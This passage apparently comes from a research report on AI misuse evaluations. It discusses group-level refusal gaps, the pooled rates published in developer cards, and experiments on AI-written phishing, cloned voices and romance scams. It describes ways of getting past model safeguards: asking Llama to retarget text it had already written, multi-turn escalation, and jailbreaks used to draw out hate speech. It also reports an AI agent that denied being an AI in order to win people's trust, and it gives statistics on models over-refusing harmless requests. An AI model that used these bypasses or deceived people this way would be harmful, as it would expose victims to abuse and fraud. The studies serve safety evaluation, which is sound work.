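The categories can change from one card to the next. *Section 8*, a summary of the appendix to the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic added a category for illegal drugs, separated disordered eating from suicide and self-harm, and merged its tests of child grooming and child sexualisation. After that merger, a model could get worse on grooming and better on sexualisation without any change in the published rate.

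### Children as users and as targets

OpenAI's tests for under-18s break down results by group, but the group is defined by who uses the model, not by who is targeted. The six categories are sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders, self-harm, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. In each, the person at risk is the teenage user. If a man asks for a sexual story about a 15-year-old girl who lives next door, the stricter rules for young users do not apply because he is an adult, so the girl depends on the rules that apply to everybody.

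But OpenAI's reason for the stricter rules also applies to her. The company is less tolerant when the same content may have "outsized or more severe impacts" on young people. A developer that accepts that one output can harm some users more than others has little reason to assume that all targets suffer equally.

Benchmarks can mix up the roles of reader and victim. *KORA Risk Taxonomy*, a list of hazards for testing how AI treats children, has a single heading for sexual content, exploitation and predation. The heading covers both pornography unsuitable for a child, where the child is the reader, and child sexual abuse material, where the child is the victim. These are separate subcategories, so a benchmark that published a score for each would keep the roles apart, while a single score for the heading would combine them.

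### What has changed since 2023

The Google DeepMind survey by Rauh and colleagues, presented at a 2024 conference on AI ethics, covers evaluations published in English between January 2018 and mid-December 2023. Most tested only text. Four tested audio and none tested video, although systems that generated convincing voices already existed. The focus on text left a serious gap for fake nudes, because the harm comes as an image. Rauh and colleagues note that people may find an image harder to forget than text.

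The survey also found that bias tests covered few groups. Of 95 evaluations of stereotyping and toxic language, 23 per cent measured whether a model linked men and women with particular jobs. Several others tested only for bias by gender or skin colour, leaving out age, religion, disability, nationality and class.

Rauh and colleagues attribute part of this to the reuse of old tests. Two datasets, Winogender and WinoBias, were built to test whether a system could work out whom a pronoun refers to. Developers then adopted them as general tests of social bias, and others copied the idea for image generators. The choice of groups therefore depended more on which tests already existed than on any study of who was at risk. The same could easily happen in misuse evaluations if developers start splitting results by whichever groups existing prompts mention.

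Some of these gaps have narrowed, at least at Anthropic and OpenAI. The survey found few tests of malicious use, but Anthropic now routinely sends its models harmful requests in 16 areas. OpenAI tests requests that combine text and images, and checks what agents do when someone asks them to commit fraud. However, its image tests concern images that users send to the model, so they don't show whether an image generator would turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude.

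The survey's criticism that most tests examined a model in isolation is also less true now. In Anthropic's long conversations, staff experts write a persona, a goal and tactics for an imaginary user, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays that user. This resembles a patient abuser's behavior more closely than a single blunt request does. But Rauh and colleagues warned that related models that evaluate each other can amplify each other's blind spots. If Opus 4.6 plays an abuser less convincingly when the target belongs to a particular group, part of the difference between that group's results and another's would come from the simulated user.

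Simulation also limits what testers can learn about effects. In a separate test, Anthropic had agents run influence campaigns using a version of the model without its usual refusal training. It classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the campaigns targeted simulated people.

### Why developers pool their results

A single rate makes models easy to compare and gives a developer less room to advertise whichever category looks best. But the comparison only works if the test stays the same. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare its latest scores with those in earlier cards, because its policies, datasets and graders change. Anthropic also updates its tests, so its figures for older models differ from those it first published. Both companies therefore print new figures for older models beside those for the new one. They could do the same for each group of targets, so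 the need for comparable figures doesn't justify publishing only an average.

Small samples are a better excuse for not breaking results down by target. Anthropic does not say how many prompts produced the 94.67 per cent figure, but it gives a margin of 0.73 percentage points. If that is an ordinary 95 per cent interval, it corresponds to about 3,600 independent answers. An even spread over 16 policy areas and seven languages would leave about 32 answers for each combination, before any split by target. Even with no failures in 32 answers, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 9 per cent.

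Even a category with its own table may include too few conversations for firm conclusions. On child safety, Fable 5.1 scored 84 per cent in long conversations and Mythos 5 scored 89 per cent, but the margins of error were six and five points, and Anthropic rightly treats the results as indistinguishable. Testers would need roughly 730 conversations with each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size, and as many again for each group they wanted to compare in the same way.

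Running that many conversations is expensive because experts have to write the scenarios and review the transcripts. Rauh and colleagues point out that human raters are slow and expensive, and that disturbing material can harm them. Automated graders reduce the cost, but people still have to check that they detect abuse of each group equally well. The law also restricts some tests, especially those that would produce sexual images.

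Recording the target of each prompt a developer already has would take far less work. Most of the resulting rates would be imprecise enough to need wide margins of error if published. But counting the prompts for each group would show which groups have hardly any, and the developer could then decide whether that was acceptable.

A developer might also worry that publishing results by target would help abusers choose victims. A hate campaign could use a table showing that a model readily insults one minority to decide whom to attack first. This worry has some force for campaigns that choose their victims by opportunity, but much less for personal abuse. A man who wants to frighten his former wife will not target a stranger instead just because the model is more willing to help with that.

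A compliance rate for each group would arguably be less useful to an abuser than information Anthropic already publishes, because it would reveal less about how to get past the safeguards. Anthropic's card says that presenting a request as an academic or historical exercise made the model slightly more likely to speak as an extremist, and that its weaknesses on child safety were concentrated on the interface without standing instructions. Anthropic evidently judged that readers should know this despite the risk.

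### What a missing figure proves

A developer may have much more detailed results than it publishes, so a category figure missing from a card is very weak evidence that nobody calculated it. Anthropic published a single rate for all 16 policy areas, but it must have had results for each one to trace most of Fable 5.1's shortfall to requests about drugs. Somebody must also have counted the "small number" of answers that helped with tools for sexual imagery.

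The cards give no comparable clue about targets within a category. A developer could publish the same card whether it found no difference between groups, found a large one, or never checked. Rauh and colleagues faced the same ambiguity in their survey and concluded that harms with few public tests often go either unassessed or unreported.

Outside reviewers working from documents alone can establish that a figure is missing, but not what it would have been. In its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Norwegian research institute Simula compared Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its stated aim was to judge how transparent and verifiable the reporting was, not to evaluate the models.

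Without published figures for each target, a charity that supports stalking victims cannot look up whether a new model is more likely than the last to help track a former partner. A company choosing a model for a dating app cannot take that into account either. Both could ask the developer, or send the model pairs of requests that differ only in the target and see which it refuses.

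## Tests of whether models refuse less when certain groups are targeted

A matched-prompt test gives a model the same harmful request about different groups. Researchers write a template such as "tell a joke that mocks [group]", insert each group in turn, and compare the refusal rates. The requests are therefore equally blatant for every group.

Most of the models tested refuse at clearly different rates depending on which group is targeted. They tend to refuse more often when the target belongs to a marginalised group, contrary to what many people would expect. These extra refusals are sometimes easy to bypass, and they can block harmless speech about the same groups.

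### The same request for 41 targets

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. They turned 800 harmful prompts from an existing, mostly synthetic safety dataset into templates, such as a request for a news report that blames a group for global conflicts. They filled every template with each of 41 groups in turn (five genders, five sexual orientations, ten religions and 21 nationalities), which made 32,800 prompts. They then sorted the answers into refusals, compliance and partial refusals, which fulfil the request but add a warning.

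Among nationalities, the models refused most often when the target was Mexican and least often when the target was American, Canadian or French. Among religions, they refused most often for Jews and Muslims and least often for Taoists. Among the five genders, two of the three models complied least often when the targets were transgender men or women, and all three complied most often when the targets were men or women. Among sexual orientations, every model complied most often when the targets were heterosexual.

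The exception was gender in GPT-4o, where the differences were not statistically significant. The paper's text gives a p-value of 0.087 and its appendix gives 0.209, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. GPT-4o may still treat genders differently. The test treated the answers about each gender as separate samples, although they came from the same 800 templates. A paired test, which compares the answers to one template across genders, could detect a smaller gap.

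The refusal rates are more reliable than the compliance rates. When two people checked 500 of the automatic labels, those for refusals scored about 98 out of 100 on F1, a standard measure of accuracy, but those for compliance scored only about 55. The automatic labelling often marked full compliance as partial refusal. Full compliance, the category that matters most for victims, was one of the hardest to label and also the rarest, making up under 4 per cent of the checked answers, compared with about 86 per cent for refusals.

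Khorramrouz and Levy also combined identities, using half the templates and 24 pairs such as "Mexican men". When models often refused requests about each identity separately, the refusal rate for the pair usually fell between the two separate rates. When models seldom refused requests about a nationality or religion, adding a transgender identity often raised the rate well above that for the nationality or religion alone. GPT-4o refused requests about some of these pairs more often than requests about transgender people in general. The rate for "American men" was roughly the lower of the rates for Americans and men, whereas pairing women with another group that models rarely refused requests about gave the higher of the two separate rates. Testers therefore cannot use the rates for separate identities to work out how well a model protects people who have both.

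### Jokes about people with less power

Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they tested five models for *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*. They wrote 80 requests for jokes, each naming a speaker and a target, and then swapped the two. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused jokes told by a wealthy person about a poor one 67.5 percentage points more often than the reverse. For jokes by a White speaker about a Black target, the gap ranged from 16 points in Claude to 44 in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner.

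Grok 4 treated most pairs more evenly. The gap in its refusal rates between rich and poor was under 4 percentage points and not statistically significant, but it refused White-on-Black jokes 25 points more often than Black-on-White jokes.

These figures come from the pair with the widest gap in each category, so they overstate the typical difference. Swapping the roles changes the speaker as well as the target, and the speaker also affects refusal rates. Naming a blind person as the speaker lowered refusals by 15.6 points on average compared with requests that named only a target. The jokes also ranged from friendly to malicious, so some refusals prevented no abuse.

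### How far the extra refusals protect people

As the earlier formula for harm per person implies, a marginalised group can receive more abuse even if models comply less often with requests targeting it, because it may face many more attempts.

Khorramrouz and Levy argue that safeguards should judge a request by its content and intent, not by whom it targets. A developer could reply that some difference in refusal rates is deliberate and justified, because the same insult is more dangerous when aimed at a group that already faces violence. But this defence works only if the extra refusals stop people from getting abusive text, and in Llama 3.1 they often did not.

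Khorramrouz and Levy looked for templates that Llama had fulfilled for one group and refused for another. They gave the model the text it had written about the first group and asked it to adapt that text to target the second. Of 500 such attempts, one annotator judged 94 per cent successful and the other 85 per cent. Many of the annotators' disagreements were over rewrites that were milder than the original text. The researchers tested the method only on Llama, so it may work less well on other models.

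Developers have a reason to care about weak protection even for groups that few people hate. If a model will write a conspiracy theory about Taoists, an antisemite can ask for one and then have the model replace Taoists with Jews.

Extra refusals also disadvantage the groups they are supposed to protect. Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3 per cent of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.5 per cent of those about Latinos, compared with 8.6 per cent across all groups. A related model, Llama 3 8B, refused to respond to a message that only said the writer was proud to be Jewish.

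Newer models can also refuse less when certain groups are targeted. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to complete 4,900 sentence openings about different groups, in English and in a Swahili translation. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English openings, including 17.8 per cent of those about a Black person, 11.8 per cent of those about an Asian person and 8.9 per cent of those about a Jewish person. It refused none in Swahili, and Gemini refused none in either language.

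Some of the openings that Zhang and colleagues call neutral, such as "A [group] is known for…", invite a stereotype, so declining to finish one is sometimes reasonable. Refusing in English but never in Swahili is harder to defend. Stereotypes about race and ethnicity were also more common in GPT-5.2's Swahili completions (51 per cent) than in its English ones (39 per cent). A test in English alone would have missed this, although the automated judge was probably less accurate in Swahili and the machine translations contained errors.

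A model can be safe without over-refusing. Across the 21 models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested, the correlation between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones was close to zero (−0.032). With so few models, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate link remains possible. But some models did badly on both measures and others did well on both. On one benchmark, the Indian model Airavata refused 40.7 per cent of harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7 per cent of harmful ones, while Qwen 2.5 7B was below 1 per cent on each.

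In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) reduced over-refusal by retraining Llama 3 8B to recognise when differences between groups are relevant, as with inherited disease. The model's refusals on 280 realistic questions about medicine, law, policy and education fell from 34.3 to 3.0 per cent. The first round of training improved its judgements but made its explanations more harmful, so Pan and colleagues added a second round to repair the explanations.

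### Disabled people and women in open-weight models

Al Hasan and Biswas's figures for individual models give little support to their conclusion that models protect disabled people much less well than racial and religious groups. The table shows harmful compliance on ToxiGen, a large set of statements about 13 groups, for every model whose overall rate was above 0.1 per cent.

| Model | Overall rate | Group with the highest rate | Rate for mental disability |
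|---|---|---|---|
| Airavata 7B | 4.22% | Mental disability, 8.99% | 8.99% |
| Silma 9B | 2.75% | Women, 3.65% | 3.14% |
| Jais 7B | 2.38% | Women, 3.80% | 2.52% |
| Teuken 7B | 0.72% | Latinos, 1.04% | 0.83% |
| Rakuten 7B | 0.57% | Latinos, 0.77% | 0.57% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.22% | Jewish people, 0.59% | 0.05% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 0.15% | Jewish people, 0.25% | 0.22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11% | Women, 0.20% | 0.06% |

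Mental disability was clearly the worst category only in Airavata, and physical disability was not the worst in any of the eight models. DeepSeek-R1 7B had its lowest rate on prompts about mental disability. All eight are small, with seven to nine billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The larger models in the study had overall rates of 0.05 per cent or less on this test and showed no particular weakness on disability.

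The prompts in ToxiGen also differ from group to group, so harder prompts might explain part of a group's high rate. They cannot fully explain Airavata's result for mental disability, because the other models received the same prompts and showed no comparable gap.

The table does show how much an average can hide in practice. In these eight models, the worst-group rate was 1.3 to 2.7 times the overall rate. Those gaps matter, but they are far smaller than in the earlier invented example, where a model with an overall rate of 1 per cent complied with a quarter of the requests aimed at one group.

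Even these differences depend on the judge. Al Hasan and Biswas had two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, label every answer. The two judges' results had a correlation of 0.990 on which models over-refused, but only 0.356 on harmful compliance. Llama 3.1 8B's overall rate of harmful compliance was 0.11 per cent under one judge and 1.12 per cent under the other. That difference is about six times the gap between the model's rates for women (0.20 per cent, or roughly 19 harmful answers) and Muslims (0.04 per cent, or roughly four). The groups could still rank in the same order under the second judge if it were equally strict about all of them, but the weak correlation gives little reason to assume that it is.

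A human check doesn't show which judge to trust. One of the researchers reviewed 50 answers on which the judges disagreed and reported agreeing with the first judge on 47 and the second on 41. Unless the check used a looser definition of agreement, those numbers should add up to no more than 50, because two conflicting labels cannot both be right.

The results for women, who are the main targets of fake nudes, are mixed. Three of the eight small models complied most often when the request targeted women, and Khorramrouz and Levy found that models complied more readily with requests to attack women than with requests to attack transgender people. But in the joke test by Kim and colleagues, four of the five models refused jokes by men about women 21 to 39 points more often than jokes by women about men. Women may therefore get more protection than men but less than some other groups that face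 abuse. None of these tests included requests for fake nudes, so they don't measure how well image generators protect women from them.

### Refusals that disappear before scoring

Some evaluations discard refusals before comparing groups. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) show that this can hide a large gap in refusal rates. They asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions, in situations such as renting out a room. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. In a second set of prompts, about decisions such as who should get housing assistance, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. The other two models never refused.

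Discarding refusals removed the gap from the results, and putting them back did not reliably reveal it. Kashif and colleagues scored the refusals with seven automated methods, including word lists and language models acting as judges. Most of the methods that could distinguish between answers scored polite refusals as unbiased, so including the refusals made North Koreans look better treated than before. One word list did show a wider gap, but only because it contained "can", which matched "I can't".

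A judge that reads one answer at a time cannot detect that a model refuses less often when requests target one group rather than another. Evaluators have to count the refusals for each targeted group and compare them.

The North Korean result shows unequal service rather than misuse. The prompts asked how to treat a tenant, a colleague or someone in need of care, so a refusal denied the user an answer without protecting anyone from an abuser. The result therefore does not show that Llama protects North Koreans twice as well as Americans. Kashif and colleagues acknowledge that the model may also have been reacting to sanctions on North Korea.

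The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content, reports in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) how ten commercial models responded to requests for flyers and poems criticising governments and their leaders. On average, the models refused 14 per cent of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34 per cent of those about countries that restrict it. Here too, only the target changed, but the extra refusals favoured repressive governments at the expense of their critics. A gap in refusal rates shows that a model treats targets differently, but whether the difference protects anyone depends on what the user asked for.

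Misuse evaluations can omit refusals in the same way. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated an earlier study in which language models wrote hate speech about 34 groups. They sent nine models three hostile and three neutral or positive prompts about each group, both on their own and inside two known jailbreaks. After discarding the refusals, they found that between 38 and 53 per cent of the remaining answers about each group were hateful. Religious groups had the highest share, and groups defined by disability or sexuality had the lowest.

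Those shares cannot show which groups the models protected best. If the models wrote ten hateful and ten harmless answers about one group, and one of each about another, both groups would have a share of 50 per cent. The judge's accuracy also varied by group. On the original study's human-labelled answers, its F1 score for detecting hate was about 0.96 for Christian targets and 0.75 for Asian targets. This variation could create or conceal differences of the size that Becker and colleagues report.

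### What newer models make harder to measure

The same study suggests that direct requests for hate speech are becoming less useful for comparing groups, at least for some companies' models. GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS produced no hate speech, although GPT-4 had produced 312 hateful answers in the original study. Mistral 7B produced 1,253 in 1,836 attempts.

If a model never complies, its rate is zero for every group, and the test cannot show whether, under more pressure, it would start complying sooner when some groups are targeted than when others are. Each model also gave only 27 answers to hostile prompts about each group, counting repeats and jailbreaks. Even if those answers were independent, finding no hate speech in them would put the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate at about 10 per cent, and they came from only three hostile prompts. A more informative test would use harder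 requests or newer jailbreaks, so that the model failed often enough for testers to compare groups.

Testing a single group in depth cannot show whether a model protects that group less well than others. In *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), the ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, describes more than 25,000 exchanges on antisemitism and extremism. Claude scored 80 out of 100, ChatGPT 57 and Grok 21, according to JNS's *'Early enough' to stop artificial intelligence from having social media's Jew-hatred problem*. Someone could use those scores to pick a model that is better at countering antisemitism, but the ADL tested no comparable material about other groups, such as Muslims or Hindus. It also designed its prompts to resemble those of ordinary users, not of people trying to cause harm.

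These studies tested their most recent commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, with sentence openings or requests for political criticism, not requests for hate speech. Both models predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The clearest findings about which groups get more protection from abuse therefore come from older models, and the gaps may be narrower or different in current ones.

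### Harassing one person over many messages

Asking a chatbot for a one-line insult to a religion has little in common with how a man might use one against his former wife. He knows her name and habits, and he could spread his requests over weeks. He might first ask for help with an apology, then for ways to reach her after she has blocked him, and later for messages that seem to come from someone else. An AI agent could also send the messages for him.

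Several studies have found that models are worse at resisting this kind of gradual approach than a single blunt request. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) compares a harmful goal stated in one message with the same goal pursued over a conversation. All three models tested gave much more harmful answers in the conversations, including models that had seemed robust to the single request.

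Davies and other researchers built AgentHarm, a benchmark of 110 malicious tasks for agents in 11 categories, including harassment. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) turned AgentHarm scenarios into step-by-step plans and had an automated tester adapt each message to the agent's last reply. The agents completed substantially more of the illicit tasks this way than when the tester gave the whole instruction at once.

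Some newer benchmarks deal directly with abuse of an individual. *Echoes of Human Malice in Agents* (Padhi, Lu and colleagues, 2025) simulates online harassment over several turns. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (2026) covers manipulation through sustained pressure, repeated contact and switching messaging channels. The tested system gave harmful help in six of 20 conversations where the user was the manipulator, and in none of 20 where the user was the victim. After the researchers added a filter designed for this kind of abuse, harmful help fell to zero.

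The 30 per cent is a rough estimate because there are so few cases, and the true rate could plausibly be from 15 to 52 per cent. The zero after filtering is similarly uncertain.

*HRGuard* (2026) provides a much larger set of 1,000 five-turn conversations. The early messages establish a relationship, and the later ones ask for increasingly practical help. When the user is the manipulator, this help can include planning a sequence of messages, choosing when to send them or hiding what is going on. The scenarios include agents with tools and lasting memory, and attempts to groom someone for money.

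These two benchmarks distinguish people who want to manipulate others from people who want help resisting manipulation, so they can help check whether a safeguard also turns victims away. They don't show whether a model protects some victims less well than others. *HRGuard* already contains two versions of its conversations that differ only in wording. Testers could vary the victim in the same way, for example by running the same stalking conversation with an ex-wife, an ex-husband, a journalist or a colleague as the target.

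Even a test like that would show a difference only if the conversation gave the model some clue about the victim, and a real stalker might provide only a phone number.

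## Experiments that measure the effect on the people who receive the output

A refusal test ends when the model answers, but a scam email does harm only when someone acts on it. One person may delete it while another clicks the link and enters a bank password. To find out who is at risk, researchers have to show the output to people and record how they respond.

### Why the text alone is not enough

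In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger befriends someone online, gains their trust over weeks or months, then persuades them to invest in a fake cryptocurrency platform. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested whether safety filters could recognise these scams before the scammer asks for money. They had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long conversations that covered only the friendship stage. Meta's filter, Llama Guard 3, flagged 97.6 per cent of a comparison set of tax scams but only 2 per cent of the friendship conversations, and all of those flags were false alarms. The messages were warm and supportive, and most would have been harmless coming from a real friend.

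The harm from a scam message depends on who replies. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and learned that scam operations contact people in bulk, look for signs of wealth, loneliness and trust, and then drop everyone else. The same opening message can therefore lead one recipient to lose their savings and take only a few seconds of another's time.

Phishing messages, which try to trick people into clicking a link or giving away personal details, also work on some recipients and not others. In the survey experiment reported in *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants rated AI-written phishing emails with different amounts of workplace detail. Details that fitted a person's job and routine made an email more convincing, but wrong or vague ones made people suspicious.

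Recipients also differ in how much a scammer can find out about them. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent phishing emails to more than 7,700 people as part of a university's security training. For some recipients, a program searched the web for their email address and had language models write a message based on what it found. These personalised emails had a click rate of 10.0 per cent, compared with 3.9 per cent for generic ones, and cost about three cents each to personalise. The click rate for generic emails was similar whether a person or a model had written them.

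### Twelve clicks from 108 older people

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers. They worked with Reuters journalists, one of whom helped recruit and interview participants. The volunteers came from a large seniors' community and a seniors' computer club, both in California, and had agreed to join a study of email behaviour. Each received one to three phishing emails, and anyone who clicked a link saw a page explaining the study. Heiding and Lermen also tested the safeguards of six models and found that GPT-5 and Claude were the least willing to help with scams aimed at older people.

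The volunteers received 268 emails, and 12 people clicked, once each. That is 4.5 per cent of the emails but 11 per cent of the people, because each person received about two and a half emails on average. A scammer can use the rate per email to estimate how many messages to send for each click. The rate per person is closer to what matters to the recipients, and it rises with the number of emails they get. If every email had an independent 4.5 per cent chance of success, 37 per cent of people who received ten emails would click at least once. Recipients would probably differ more than this assumes, since some people click on many things and others on almost nothing.

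Confusing the share of people who clicked with the share of emails clicked can make an age difference appear where none exists. Eleven per cent of the older people clicked, nearly three times the 3.9 per cent click rate for generic emails at the university. But the university rate is per email, and the older people's rate per email was 4.5 per cent. Even that comparison shows little, because the two studies used different emails and recruited people in different ways.

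The results for each company's models rest on very few clicks. The intervals below use the Wilson method, which still works when nobody clicks.

| Models that wrote the emails | Emails sent | Clicks | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 91 | 8 | 8.8% | 4.5–16.4% |
| Grok | 83 | 3 | 3.6% | 1.2–10.1% |
| Claude | 22 | 1 | 4.5% | 0.8–21.8% |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 0 | 0% | 0–8.8% |
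| GPT | 33 | 0 | 0% | 0–10.4% |

(These counts add up to 269 emails, one more than the paper's total.) All the intervals overlap, so the table cannot show which company's models write the most effective scams. The emails also used different templates, and an offer of free coffee may attract more clicks than a notice about benefits, whichever model writes it.

Heiding and Lermen describe everyone who clicked as compromised, although a real scammer would still have to get money or a password out of the person to cause a loss. However, the volunteers may have been more careful than usual, because they knew they had joined a study about emails and received several within a few days. One person who clicked, a retired doctor aged 85, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but the bank declined the payment.

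The study's main limit is that it had no younger comparison group. It shows that AI-written emails can deceive some older people, but not that older people are more susceptible, since younger people might have clicked just as often.

### Whether older people are easier to deceive

Studies that compare age groups disagree, partly because they measure different things. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* reviews earlier work and reports that vulnerability consistently rose with age in experiments that sent people fake phishing emails without warning. Laboratory studies, in which people know they are judging emails or websites, have given mixed results. In one, younger adults were more likely than older adults to give sensitive information to phishing websites.

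In *When Trust Overrides Caution*, Lukins, Chitare and colleagues (2025) sent people a realistic email that seemed to come from someone they knew. Of the 20 recipients aged 18 to 25, 13 (65 per cent) entered personal information on the fake website it linked to, compared with 19 of the 21 aged 65 or over (90 per cent). An exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.07, so chance could explain the gap. The rate among younger people is also alarming.

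*Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a review of research on scam texts, gives success rates of 4.17 per cent for people aged 18 to 24, 11.72 per cent for ages 25 to 34, 10.00 per cent for ages 35 to 44 and 25 per cent for people over 45. But age made little difference when researchers asked people to tell real texts from fake ones. The review suggests that younger people were safer because they were more cautious with all messages, while older people felt more comfortable with them.

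Laboratory tests have continued to find small differences or none between younger and older people. Alberts, Espiritu and Castel (2026), in *Spot the Scam*, showed 48 emails, half of them scams, to 106 university students aged 18 to 34 and to 108 people aged 54 to 81. The emails came from personal inboxes, an earlier study and websites about phishing. The younger group recognised 74 per cent of the scams and the older group 73 per cent. The older group was slightly worse at recognising legitimate emails, getting 55 per cent of them right compared with 60 per cent for the younger group.

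Halfway through, some participants practised finding warning signs in scam emails. Younger people who practised got better at recognising scams but worse at recognising legitimate emails. The training had made them more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart. *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025), a separate experiment on checking links, found no effect of age in its control group, although older people did worse on phishing emails in one comparison group.

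The field experiments are better evidence about harm because participants in laboratory tests are told to look for scams, unlike the targets of real ones. Some of the people Lukins and colleagues deceived had noticed warning signs but ignored them because they trusted the apparent sender. A test of how well people recognise scams would have missed this. The field results make it plausible that older people are more susceptible to some scams, but they do not establish how much more, because they come from small samples or broad age bands.

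There is less evidence on how age affects people's responses to AI-written messages. Yubico, which sells security keys, commissioned a survey of 18,000 employed adults in nine countries. Between 45 and 47 per cent of each generation recognised a phishing email written by AI, according to eSecurity Planet's *Most People Can’t Tell AI Phishing Emails from the Real Thing*. The survey left out retired people, who may be more at risk.

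The youngest group fared worse on another question in the same survey. BetaNews' *Gen Z most likely to fall for phishing attacks* reports that 62 per cent of Gen Z said they had interacted with a phishing message in the past year, compared with 44 per cent of all participants. Younger people may be easier to deceive, receive more phishing messages, or be more willing to admit a mistake. An experiment that sends everyone the same messages could separate these explanations.

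### Cloned voices and online friendships

Heiding and Lermen also took part in a much larger experiment on scam phone calls, reported in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026). In it, 4,100 US adults listened to a recording of a scam call or read its transcript. Overall, 16.5 per cent said they would comply with the caller's request or were unsure.

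The average compliance rate hides large differences between scams. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* reports that 36.1 per cent of people complied when a cloned voice played a sister in distress. The odds of complying were 5.33 times those for a fake call about a credit card, which implies a rate of about 10 per cent for the card scam. A refusal test that counted one script for each scam would give the two scams equal weight.

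The summary compares results across scams and voices, but not across age groups. Its figures also describe what people said they would do after hearing about an imaginary situation. Someone who believed their sister was really in danger might be more likely to comply, or might hang up and call her.

Older people seem to find AI speech harder to recognise. In *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function*, middle-aged and older adults were worse than younger ones at telling a computer-generated voice from a human one, even when they had heard every word correctly. People who were better at hearing emotion in a voice were also better at recognising AI speech. Similarly, participants in *When fakes feel real* judged AI-generated images more real than genuine ones, and this bias was stronger among older adults.

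In the phone experiment, the best predictor of whether people would comply was how persuasive they found the caller, regardless of whether they thought the voice was human. Someone can fail to recognise an AI voice and still refuse to send money, so a lower recognition rate among older people would not by itself show that they lose more to cloned voices.

The target's relationship to the imitated speaker may also matter. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* tested clones of strangers' voices and suggests that clones might be less convincing to people who know the speaker well. But *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) tried calls with cloned voices and familiar phone numbers on seven pairs of relatives or friends, and found that the clones could still be very persuasive. The participants saw agreeing on a secret family password as the only immediate defence. Seven pairs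 are too few to compare ages or estimate how often the scam would work.

Gressel and colleagues tested whether AI could gain people's trust in online friendships over a week. Each of 22 participants exchanged messages with two partners and believed that both were human. One was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent that made typing mistakes, waited before replying and denied being an AI. At the end, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 per cent of participants (about ten people), and the human persuaded 18 per cent (about four).

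The experiment does not show that AI is better than a professional scammer, because the human partners had far less practice than real scammers and the human and AI partners recommended different apps. It also does not compare ages, because the 22 participants, who ranged from 18 to over 65, were too few to divide into groups. Most participants had university degrees, and Gressel and colleagues suspect that typical victims would be easier to deceive.

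### Judging advice with and without the user's circumstances

Researchers can also account for the recipient without contacting anyone, by describing a person to an automated judge. Kempermann and colleagues did this in the study of health and money advice described earlier, which covered GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium or high vulnerability. OpenAI's o3 model then scored each answer for safety, from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), both for a generic user and for a user with one of these profiles. The scores reflected how likely and severe any harm would be, and whether the answer contained adequate safeguards.

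The drop from 5 to 3 mentioned earlier applied to highly vulnerable users. For users with medium vulnerability, the score for health advice fell to 4, while the score for financial advice barely changed. For users with low vulnerability, the scores stayed at 5 or rose towards 6. The generic score was therefore too high for the people most at risk and slightly too low for those least at risk.

A model judge assigned these scores, and nobody followed the advice to see what would happen. Kempermann and colleagues improved the judge's instructions by reading its reasoning on sample cases, but this does not replace checking its scores against human experts, which they did not do. If a profile mentions debt and illness, the judge might give a lower score because the profile sounds alarming, even if the advice would not harm that person.

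A second experiment tested how much it helps when users describe their own circumstances. For each topic, 100 people who regularly used chatbots ranked 14 personal details by how likely they would be to mention them, and ten professionals ranked the same details by how much they mattered for safety. The researchers then added one, three or five of the top-ranked details to each question. For highly vulnerable users, the safety score rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score without a profile. Which ranking the researchers used made no significant difference, because users and professionals largely ranked the same details highest.

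The study concerns advice to users, so it applies to misuse only by analogy. A tester could give a judge a profile of the person who would receive a scam, and the judge might then rate the same script as more harmful to an isolated widower than to a bank's fraud investigator. But the finding that the chatbot gave safer advice when it had more details about the user does not carry over, because more details about a target help a scammer write a better scam, as the higher click rate for personalised emails shows.

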